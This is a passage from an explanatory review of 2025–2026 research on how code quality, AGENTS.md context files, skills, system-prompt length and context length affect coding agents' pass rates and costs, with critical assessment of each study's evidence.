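Full agents depend on familiar names too. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a translator between an agent and the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. The translator changed the names the agent saw throughout the code, so a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, and converted the agent's commands back before running them. For the three models tested this way, renaming alone lowered the share of tasks solved by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points and raised input tokens by 108% to 218%.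 With all of the study's changes applied together, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix in one task from Django, a widely used web framework.

Reordering the functions within files lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewriting the code around the bug lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of these two changes relative to renaming, because Chen and colleagues made them only in the parts of the repository that the correct fix involved but applied the renaming everywhere.

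The models' training data probably included these repositories, and often the fixes, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the full set of changes, but used 22% more input tokens with the changes. They conclude that the changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder to solve. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On the older benchmark, the same changes reduced the number of tasks this model solved by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

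The experiment doesn't separate familiarity from another possible cause, which is how accurately the names describe the code. "LedgerSuite" is a less accurate name than "QuerySet" for a set of database queries, so the agent lost some meaning as well as familiar cues.

An agent can work with unfamiliar names if its context contains the relevant facts. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) invented four software libraries and asked models to update programs that used them. All 154 runs failed completely when the models could see neither the files nor the rules for the update. With both in the prompt, 299 of 300 runs met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. For a well-known library, some of that information is already in the model's weights, and the names help the model recall it.

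### Why single calls and agents can give different answers

CodeScene, a company that sells a rival measure of code quality, has also studied whether cleaner code is easier for models to work with. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs from coding contests, then ran each program's tests. They graded the programs with the company's CodeHealth score, which runs from 1 to 10 and falls with problems such as deep nesting and overlong functions. For five mid-sized models, each working in a single call, the share of programs broken was 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points lower among those scoring at least 9 than among the rest.

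The difference was 2.7 points for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1.4 points for Claude Code running the same model. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these two tests used only 1,000 programs, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The CodeScene result is also weaker evidence about cause than it first appears, because the healthy and unhealthy code came from different programs, and the unhealthy ones may have solved harder problems. Trivedi and Schmitt avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same software. CodeHealth also predicts failure only weakly. Simple classifiers that Borg and colleagues trained on CodeHealth and two other measures did only slightly better than chance at identifying which refactorings would fail.

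A model in a single call has to answer from the text it was given, but an agent that finds a name confusing can search again, open another file or run the program. Poor code may therefore lead to extra steps instead of a wrong answer, which would affect the agent's footprint but not its pass rate. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern. In their renamed and rewritten repositories, more than 80% of the extra actions were for finding and examining code, and less than 20% were for editing and testing. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which explored the most, lost 6.0 points, while GPT-5.4-mini, which took far fewer steps, lost 11.2.

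In the CodeScene study, Claude Code broke only about 5% of programs, whereas Sonnet 4.5 on its own broke about 15%. This was mainly because Claude Code attempted less, often just renaming variables and tidying the formatting. The researchers had switched off its command line, so it could not have run any tests, and its result is probably not another example of an agent recovering from messy code.

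An agent exploring a repository can skip an irrelevant document, but not the contents of a file it has to edit. When Mohammadi and colleagues added irrelevant material to a repository as separate documents, Claude Code completed the task in two of three runs and Codex in all three. When they put irrelevant code inside the files that needed editing, Claude Code succeeded in one of six runs and Codex in two of six. These groups are far too small to settle anything, and the researchers call them exploratory, but they suggest that the location of clutter may matter more than the amount.

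The single-call experiments also made more drastic changes than the agent experiments. Vegetable names are much worse than anything in an ordinary untidy codebase, whereas Trivedi and Schmitt used agents to degrade repositories, aiming for code that a careless team might have written.

### When the agent wrote the code

Trivedi and Schmitt measured one task at a time, which leaves open whether small disadvantages add up as agents keep working on the same software. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how agents change a codebase over time. Their benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend the program it wrote earlier. It gets no record of the previous conversation, so the code is its only source of information about its earlier work.

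They tracked two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. For each function f,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC its number of lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with CC above 10, divided by the total.

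Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the sequences and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, a main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python repositories from GitHub, where it also rose less often and more slowly. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last.

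The mess may not have caused the rising cost, because the programs were also getting bigger and had more requirements to satisfy. One part of the experiment is evidence against a large effect. Orlanski and colleagues gave some agents a prompt listing bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5 then wrote much cleaner code, with average erosion of 0.21 instead of 0.49. But the share of stages at which its program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the cost per stage rose from $1.51 to $1.68. If clean code made later stages much easier, we would expect the pass rate to rise and the cost to fall. The prompt may have drawn the model's attention away from correctness, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clean code either. Over three to eight stages, at least, there is no sign that the benefits of cleaner code outweigh the drawbacks of prompting for it.

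### Tests, history and decisions as context

An agent can read the other files in a repository as well as the source code. Barba (2026) argues in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* that the habits that make research software reproducible amount to "context engineering at the timescale of a codebase". Barba has campaigned for these habits for more than a decade, but success has been modest because they take effort now and the benefits come later. An agent can reduce the effort by drafting the necessary files, though a person then has to check them. The benefits also come sooner, because the agent can use the files in its next session.

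Besides an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, Barba recommends four things:

- tests that record how trusted functions currently behave, so that an agent can check its own changes
- a commit history, the log of changes to the code, with messages that give the reason for each change
- a predictable layout, which an agent can understand from a list of the folders
- a record of decisions, including the alternatives that the team rejected

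The last is meant to preserve what the code can't show. Barba's example is a team that stores large matrices in a compressed format because the ordinary format would run out of memory. Without a note explaining why, a newcomer might switch back and run out of memory, and so might an agent, which starts every session as a newcomer.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its main support is that people with different aims have arrived at similar advice. For example, a GitHub analysis of more than 2,500 instruction files found that the effective ones cover much the same topics. This agreement makes the advice plausible, but it doesn't show how much any of it helps.

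Written decisions have the best experimental support of the four. Mohammadi and colleagues built repositories in which a written standard contradicted the existing code, for example on whether to store money as whole cents. Agents followed the document in all 39 trials, even when it called for the worse practice. In a further test, they used the better practice 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and only good code to imitate, and 0% with an outdated standard. A decision record can therefore give agents information they often fail to pick up from code, but an outdated record may be worse than none.

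The evidence for the rest is patchier. The savings on multi-module tasks fit Barba's claim about layout, but Trivedi and Schmitt changed much more than layout. Tests do contain information an agent can use. Mohammadi and colleagues had to hide them in one experiment because they revealed values the agent wasn't supposed to see. That doesn't show how much a good test suite improves an agent's work, and Trivedi and Schmitt gave both versions of each repository equivalent tests, so their comparison doesn't measure this either. None of these experiments varied the commit history. Researchers have tested instruction files directly, with mixed results that need separate discussion.

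### What is left of the contrast

Refactoring the code an agent edits changes what the model receives, so by the identical-tokens test that code belongs in the same category as the prompt. The program's own tests can confirm that the software still behaves as before, but they don't measure whether the next agent will navigate the code more easily.

The likely size of the effect depends on the change. Ordinary tidying has so far changed the agent's footprint slightly and has not measurably changed its pass rate, so a team has little reason to expect its agent to solve harder tasks after a cleanup. Renaming things throughout a well-known codebase is riskier, because it removes names that the model may have memorised as well as names that describe what the code does. In a private codebase, only the loss of descriptive names applies, and no experiment here isolates that loss in a full agent.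 To find out, a team would have to run its agent on both versions of the code enough times to distinguish a real difference from noise, as it would when comparing two versions of a prompt.

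## Do instruction files and skills make agents better?

Adding a context file such as AGENTS.md is one of the easiest ways to change what an agent receives. More than 60,000 public repositories have such a file, according to the format's website, and many harnesses have a command that makes the agent write one. These files clearly change what agents do, but it is much less clear that they help agents solve more tasks.

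### Context files and the pass rate

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the usual bug-fixing benchmark. None of the repositories has a developer-written context file, so each agent generated one with the command its maker recommends.

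A second set of 138 tasks tested files that people had written. The tasks came from 12 less famous Python repositories whose developers had already added a context file, 641 words long on average. Each agent attempted the tasks with no file, with a generated file and with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved only if the finished code passed every test. The table gives the share of these tasks solved.

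| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, generated files lowered the pass rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). Developers' files beat generated ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038), but this result is only suggestive, because it would not remain significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons.

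Each agent attempted each task once per condition, and the standard error on each figure in the table is about 4 points, so Claude Code's apparent 8-point drop with a generated file and Qwen Code's 8-point gain with the developers' file could both be partly noise. The results fit a true average gain of 2 or 3 points from developers' files as well as they fit no gain.

The extra cost is much more certain. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%.

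### What the agents did differently

The context files changed how the agents worked. The agents ran uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of this gap may exist because a file is likely to mention uv only if the project uses it. But on the same tasks, the agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files with a context file than without one.

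This extra work probably explains the extra cost. GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite with a generated file, which Gloaguen and colleagues take as a sign that the added instructions made the task harder. When they deleted the testing sections from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 16% on one set of tasks and 21% on the other, with no significant change in the pass rate.

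Pass rates don't measure everything a context file is for. Many of the instructions concern conventions, such as which package manager to use or how to format code, and an agent can break all of them and still pass the hidden tests. A team that mainly wants its agent to follow house style may find the files worth the money, because there is evidence that agents follow the instructions in them.

Repository overviews, by contrast, are meant to help the agent find the relevant code sooner. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had one, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. For GPT-5.1 mini, they increased the number, because the model spent steps searching for the context file and rereading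 it even though the harness had already put it in the context.

The likely reason is that an overview repeats what the agent can easily find out for itself. The agent can list a folder or search for a function name in one step, and the README often covers the rest. To test this, the researchers deleted the other documentation from the repositories, including the docs folders and example code, and reran three of the agents. Generated files now raised the pass rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. The gain is small but consistent with the explanation. Many small projects have hardly any other documentation, which may be why some programmers report that a context file helped a lot.

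### Does the way of supplying the file matter?

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents with and without this kind of text under three conditions. In the first, the agent got none. In the second, its instructions included the whole AGENTS.md. In the third, it got a folder of wiki pages and a hint to consult them, so it could open a page when it needed one. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times each per condition, for 288 scored runs.

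Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with nothing, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with the wiki. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% in the same three conditions. The study detected no effect, but it could have missed a very large one. In Khatri's simulation, a true difference of 30 points would have been significant only 57% of the time. Most tasks were so easy or so hard for a given agent that it passed or failed every time, whatever it was given. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks, and repeating the same 17 tasks more often would help much less than adding new ones.

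The near misses are more informative than the pass rates. One task, in a library for Google's Firebase service, required the agent to refresh login tokens proactively, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent knew the relevant rule but implemented the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents failed because of how they designed and wrote the code, and that a fact about the repository would not have helped. When both agents attempted these two tasks again under all three conditions, the context file never turned a failure into a pass.

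One repository did show a change in how an agent worked. Opshin is a compiler whose context file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its instructions, and 1.67 times with the same text as a wiki page. The average attempt took 2,689 seconds without the warning and a little over 2,000 with it in either form.

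This evidence is thin. The counts come from four tasks, one of which went slightly the other way (p = 0.25), and Khatri found the pattern while looking for explanations after the main analysis. Codex took about as long in every condition. The mechanism is still plausible, because otherwise the agent could learn how slow the tests were only by starting them and waiting.

### Why studies disagree about cost

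An earlier study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that context files make agents faster. Codex recreated 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without each repository's own AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3, and median output tokens fell by 16.58%. Median total tokens barely changed, because most of the tokens in an agent's session are input.

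They did not measure whether the changes were correct. They checked 50 of the results by hand to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but this check would not reveal whether a faster agent was doing slightly worse work.

Khatri suggests that the two earlier studies disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude models, and different tasks are hard for each. But Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with a model closely related to the one Lulla and colleagues used. Codex's average cost on the second set of tasks rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files, so the choice of agent probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

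The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A model generates output tokens one at a time, so fewer of them usually means a shorter wait, but the cost also depends on all the input. The tasks also differed in size. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files, whereas some tasks in the other study involved well over a thousand lines. Neither difference explains why agents with a context file took more steps in one study and wrote less in the other.

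Whether a context file raises or lowers costs probably depends largely on its content. If agents mostly follow the file, an instruction to run every check adds work, and a warning against running a 20-minute test suite saves it. The opshin runs and the savings from deleting the testing sections both fit this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by giving agents different human-written files for the same tasks. For now, a team shouldn't assume that a context file will raise or lower its costs without checking the instructions in it.

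### How an agent loads a skill

The model receives a context file for every task, but it receives a skill only if it requests one. In an example from *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to make a web server read each request's headers, and the repository contains a skill called "Request header reading".

1. At the start of the session, the harness puts the skill's name and description into the context, next to those of any other skills. The description states what the skill covers and when to use it.
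2. The user's request arrives, and the model either asks for the skill or gets on with the task without it.
3. If the model asks for the skill, the harness adds its body, the full written procedure, to the context.
4. The body may mention scripts or reference documents. These stay on disk until the model opens or runs them.

Engineers call this progressive disclosure, and it can save a lot of input. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 767,000 public skills and found a median body length of about 1,200 tokens. Twenty bodies of that length would add 24,000 tokens to every call, while twenty entries of about 125 tokens each, the size that 0xkato recorded in Codex, would add 2,500.

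Harnesses can treat tools the same way, as Codex did with the add-on tools in 0xkato's test. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that Claude Code also defers some of its own tools, so the model has to look up their full definitions with a search tool before using them.

The drawback is that the model has to decide whether to load a skill before the skill's body is in the context. Rewriting the body therefore cannot affect that decision, which depends only on the skill's name, its description and the rest of the context. Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which 26.4% of skills sampled from public repositories had no description that would help a model decide.

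Missed skills matter more when a task needs several skills. If a task requires four skills and the agent loads each with an independent probability of 0.6, it will load all four only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and Lee and colleagues have designed an experiment with 20,400 runs to measure the real rates. On SkillsBench, agents usually opened the skills, but each task came with only a handful, all chosen to suit it.

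### Where skills raise the pass rate

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, and each task comes with one to seven skills that people prepared. The skills had to contain expertise for a whole class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. The instructions never told the agent which skill to use. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the skills. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

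| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
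| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

In one task, agents had to use records of water flow to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill gave the name of the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and the function calls needed to fit it. With the skill, agents passed 68.5% of the time.

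These effects are much larger than those of context files, but the tasks were chosen to show them. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with the skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The skills also came from the top quarter on the researchers' own quality scale. The 16.6-point average is therefore for good skills on tasks that suit them, which Li and colleagues call an optimistic scenario.

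Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested the same tasks and skills with nine combinations of model and harness and found gains of 4.6 to 19.5 points. They then ran a test closer to what most users do. For the 23 tasks that came with a single skill, they replaced that skill with the most relevant one they found by searching 37,596 published skills.

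Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 36.2% of these runs without a skill, 49.3% with the benchmark's own skill and 42.0% with the top search result. A DeepSeek model, in a different harness, passed 29.0%, 44.9% and 40.6%. A smaller Qwen model passed 17.4%, 18.8% and 14.5%, so it did slightly worse with the search result than with no skill. With 23 tasks, a gap of a few points means little, but all three models did worse with the search result than with the benchmark's skill.

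Agents did even worse with skills they wrote themselves. Li and colleagues asked three agents to write skills for each task, then attempt the task in a new session with only those skills. Their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-prepared skills raised their pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

The researchers' audit of individual runs found that some of the generated skills contained confident mistakes, and that one Claude Code run spent so long writing the skill that it never produced an answer. But in most of the Codex and Gemini runs they examined, the agent never opened the skill it had been given, so the skill's contents can't have misled it. The headline figures are therefore weaker evidence about the quality of self-written skills than they appear, and they don't clearly show that a model can't write down expertise it doesn't have. Still, having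 an agent write its own skill before each task looks like a poor substitute for expertise that someone has already checked. Instructions that a program refines over many trials are a separate case.

### Where skills do nothing or cause harm

Software engineering had one of the smallest gains on SkillsBench, and a study devoted to it found almost none. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 98 public skills with a real repository and had a model derive ten requirements from each skill. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every requirement with and without the skill, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it.

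Of the 98 skills, 92 had no statistically significant effect, four helped and two did harm. If none had a real effect, testing at the 5% level would still produce about five significant results by chance, so six significant results are weak evidence on their own. The largest gain and the largest loss are more convincing because each had the same direction in all four combinations.

The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from a skill for Viper, a library that Go programs use to read their settings. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only half of the 40 runs without it. Agents that wrote their own settings code often failed the checks. The requirements came from the skill, so the checks probably favoured its approach. Even so, the skill supplied a step that the agents often left out.

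The largest loss, 17.0 points, came from a skill on writing concurrent programs in Python. Han and colleagues explain a different case in more detail. A task asked for four workflow files in a folder called ci. The skill contained a template for that kind of file, but the template's first line named another folder. Without the skill, the agent put the files in the right folder and passed all 16 checks. With it, the agent used the template's folder and failed 14 of them. A prompt has no rule that makes the user's instruction override a template, and here the agent followed the more detailed text.

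A skill can also recommend a good method that the agent cannot carry out. One SkillsBench task is to schedule exams, and its skills favour integer programming, an exact but demanding way to find the best timetable. Cheng and colleagues report that a DeepSeek model in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one failed run, it made an error in the formula and kept debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills, and in one it switched to a simpler method after its solver stopped.

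On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. With only three runs per condition, chance will have produced some of those reversals, but the exam example suggests that others are probably real.

Agents seem to do worse when a skill is sent with every prompt, whether or not they need it. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested this with 31 public web-development skills and four models. Success fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points, and token use rose by 72% to 394%. They also replaced each skill with an irrelevant one of about the same length. This lowered success by 3.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.5 points for a Qwen model, which suggests that length was the main problem for those two. For GPT-5.1 and a DeepSeek model, the irrelevant text did almost no damage, and most of the small loss came from the relevant skill's content.

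Those explanations are tentative, because three repeats of the same Sonnet condition differed by about 4 points, as much as the effect. Sonnet 4 is also an old model now. The increase in tokens is harder to dispute, and loading on demand is meant to avoid it.

Like context files, skills can make an agent check its work more. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), agents with skills based on a developer's past sessions used more turns, tokens and tool calls than agents without them. The share of runs that reported successful validation rose from 43.1% to 58.9%. Generic skills and skills based on another developer chosen at random had similar effects, so the personal details don't seem to have caused these changes.

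### Why skills might help where general files do not

Loading skills on demand does not explain the gap between SkillsBench and the context-file studies. Cheng and colleagues explicitly told agents to consult the skills and found large gains, while Han and colleagues loaded each skill in full at the start and found almost none. Neither study required the agent to work out for itself that a skill was relevant, so the difference in their results must come mostly from the skills and the tasks.

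Part of the difference between the SkillsBench and context-file results comes from how the tasks were chosen. SkillsBench looked for tasks where skills would help, while the context-file studies did not choose tasks that way. A project's context file also has to serve every task that comes up, so most of it will be irrelevant to any one task.

The benefit probably also depends on whether the instructions add information the agent lacks. Models are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary programming and can read the repository for the rest, so a general description of a Python project adds little. They are less likely to have learned which distribution hydrologists fit to flood records, and the task's files would not contain that information. This would explain why natural science gained more than twice as much as software engineering, and why generated context files started to help once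 the other documentation was gone.

Han and colleagues tested a skill for Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript programs, with four combinations of agent and model. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the test tools for only four of the ten requirements and usually submitted code it had never run. With the skill, it installed them for all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The same skill gave the other three combinations no consistent benefit, because they already installed the tools nearly every time.

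A skill also has to cover the steps a task requires, not just match its subject. For a task that involved cleaning laboratory data, the search used by Cheng and colleagues ranked a medical unit converter first. But the converter needed the data's units as input, and working those out was much of the task. When the researchers broke each task into its basic operations and ranked skills by how many they supported, the pass rate with the top-ranked skill rose by 4.35 to 5.80 points.

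Standing text may help mainly when it gives the agent something it needs, doesn't know and can't easily look up. A line in AGENTS.md about a 20-minute test suite meets that standard, but a long skill about good coding habits may not. This is an interpretation of studies that differ in many other ways. Testing it properly would mean giving agents the same text as a context file and as a skill across many tasks. Of the work discussed here, the opshin runs come closest to that.

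### Anthropic's shorter system prompt

If standing instructions help only when they supply something the model lacks, instructions written for one model may become useless for its successor. Anthropic reported something like this in July 2026, after removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

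For example, the old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default, and to keep any comment to "one short line max". Anthropic knew that this would sometimes be wrong, since a user may like comments and complicated code may need a longer explanation. It kept the rule because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, and having too few seemed the lesser problem. The new prompt tells the model to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom", so the model now has to judge each case from the files it is editing.

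Fixed rules had also begun to conflict. In transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests with different instructions about comments or documentation from the system prompt, a skill and the user. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so. This is consistent with the extra reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used when given a context file.

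The 80% figure overstates how much guidance disappeared. Detailed instructions for reviewing and verifying code became skills, and instructions for using a tool moved into that tool's description. Other passages were repetitions that earlier models had needed. The change combined deletion with a switch to loading on demand, and the published result doesn't separate the two.

This is also a developer's report on its own product. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluations or say how many times it ran them, and too few runs would not reveal a drop of a point or two. Coding evaluations may also miss rare but serious mistakes that some of the old rules were meant to prevent, such as deleting a user's files. But Anthropic has a strong commercial reason not to make Claude Code worse, and it can test changes on far more sessions than an academic group could.

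Anthropic suggests that users leave out of a context file whatever the agent can learn from the repository, and Gloaguen and colleagues give similar advice based on their experiments. Anthropic would use most of the space for "gotchas", such as a project that keeps all its type definitions in one file.

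## Do agents get worse as their context grows?

A context file or a skill usually adds a few thousand tokens at most, but an agent's own history can add hundreds of thousands. The name for the loss of accuracy that can follow, context rot, suggests a single process, but at least four things change as an agent works:

- The context contains more tokens.
- The text the agent needs is in a different place, often a long way from the end.
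- More of the surrounding text resembles what the agent needs or contradicts it.
- The agent has taken more steps, each of which depends on earlier ones.

Agents would fail more often on longer tasks even if context length had no effect. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a 100-step task only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Because the context grows with each step, a graph of success against context length would show a steep decline, but shortening the context wouldn't raise the success rate.

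### How attention divides between tokens

Attention layers, which mix information from earlier tokens into the current one, help explain why some added text should do more damage than other text. The layer gives each token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the token with the evidence scores s* and the others score sⱼ, the evidence gets a share of

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

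This is the softmax formula. A real layer runs this computation in several parallel units called heads, and the evidence usually covers several tokens, but one head and one token are enough for an example.

Suppose the evidence scores 8 and the context also contains 1,000 neutral tokens that score −2 each. Since e⁸ ≈ 2,981 and e⁻² ≈ 0.135, the neutral tokens contribute about 135 in total, and the evidence receives 2,981/3,116 ≈ 0.96 of the attention. Now suppose instead the only other token is a rival that scores 7.5, such as an old value of the same setting. Since e^7.5 ≈ 1,808, the evidence's share falls to 2,981/4,789 ≈ 0.62. Three such rivals would reduce it to 0.35. At these scores, one rival receives as much attention as about 13,400 neutral tokens.

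Under the formula, a longer context can still reduce attention to the evidence. With 32,000 neutral tokens scoring −2, the evidence would keep only 0.41 of the attention. If those tokens scored −6, it would keep 0.97. The effect of length therefore depends on how low a model scores irrelevant text. Training can change those scores, and researchers have to measure them.

### The early evidence

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models used evidence best when it was near the beginning or end of the context, and worst when it was in the middle.

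Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including the leading ones of the time. Most of its tests hid one sentence, the needle, in a long text and asked a question that only that sentence answered. In the usual version of this test, the question repeats the needle's wording, so a model can find the answer by matching words, and models already scored almost perfectly. Chroma varied how closely the question and needle matched in meaning, and tested each combination at eight lengths, with the needle in 11 positions.

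In Chroma's tests, models became less accurate at finding the needle, the sentence that answers the question, as the text grew. Accuracy fell faster when the question and needle had less in common. Adding one distractor, a sentence that resembles the needle but doesn't answer the question, also lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others, and these differences grew with the length of the text. The needle's position made no notable difference to whether models found it. In a separate task, models copied a long run of identical words with one different word in it, and they were best at reproducing the different word when it came early.

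Chroma also ran a test closer to what a chat assistant does. Models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved their results with both versions, but they still did better with the short one. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history didn't give the dates it needed, although the dates were there.

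Chroma concluded that length itself lowered performance, but its experiment doesn't quite show this. The question stayed the same while the text around it grew, but that text came from essays or research papers, and Chroma had written many of the needles to suit its main topics. Longer texts therefore also contained more passages that resembled the answer, although Chroma checked that none of them gave it. Chroma also sells search software for AI applications, so it benefits if developers think models need short, carefully selected contexts.

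### Length or competition?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of context length. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and put the facts at the start and the question at the end, with filler in between. They also asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the facts word for word. Both models could usually do this even at lengths where they got many more answers wrong than on the original short problems.

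The researchers first used essays as filler, then switched to blank spaces because the essays might have distracted the models. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, accuracy still fell by at least 7 percentage points on every task. Accuracy also fell when the researchers moved the facts next to the question, by up to 20 points for Llama and up to 17 for Mistral.

Finally, they hid the filler from the attention layers. The model could then attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short version, but the position numbers of the facts and the question were 30,000 apart. Llama's accuracy fell by 19.6 points on school arithmetic problems and 50 points on a task of adding three numbers from a list. Mistral's fell by 15.1 and 34 points on the same tasks.

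Larger models did much better, even in 2025. With 30,000 tokens of visible spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still answered every question on the adding task correctly. On the school arithmetic, GPT-4o's score fell by 7 points and Gemini's rose by 6.2. The paper gives identical figures for Claude on two tasks, presumably by mistake, so its Claude results are best ignored.

Yinuo Liu (not the first author of *Lost in the Middle*) disputes the conclusion in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026). Each context in the experiment contained a sentence giving the secret code of something, such as the river, and ended by asking for that code. The rest of the context was either neutral text, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or more sentences of the same form about things from a list of 51. Some of those sentences gave a different code for the river.

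With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters found the code at least 96% of the time. Three of the four other models were also nearly perfect, but Liu tested them with only up to about 4,000 tokens of neutral text. With competing sentences in the same positions, the Qwen model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu also measured the evidence's share of attention, a*, averaged over the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials at lengths of up to about 2,000 tokens, log(1/a*) explained 35% to 58% of the variation in errors, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In the Qwen model, a moderate loss of attention had little effect on errors, but they rose steeply once the share fell below about 0.35. Such a model could seem unaffected by a growing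 context and then fail suddenly. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so these results show only a correlation.

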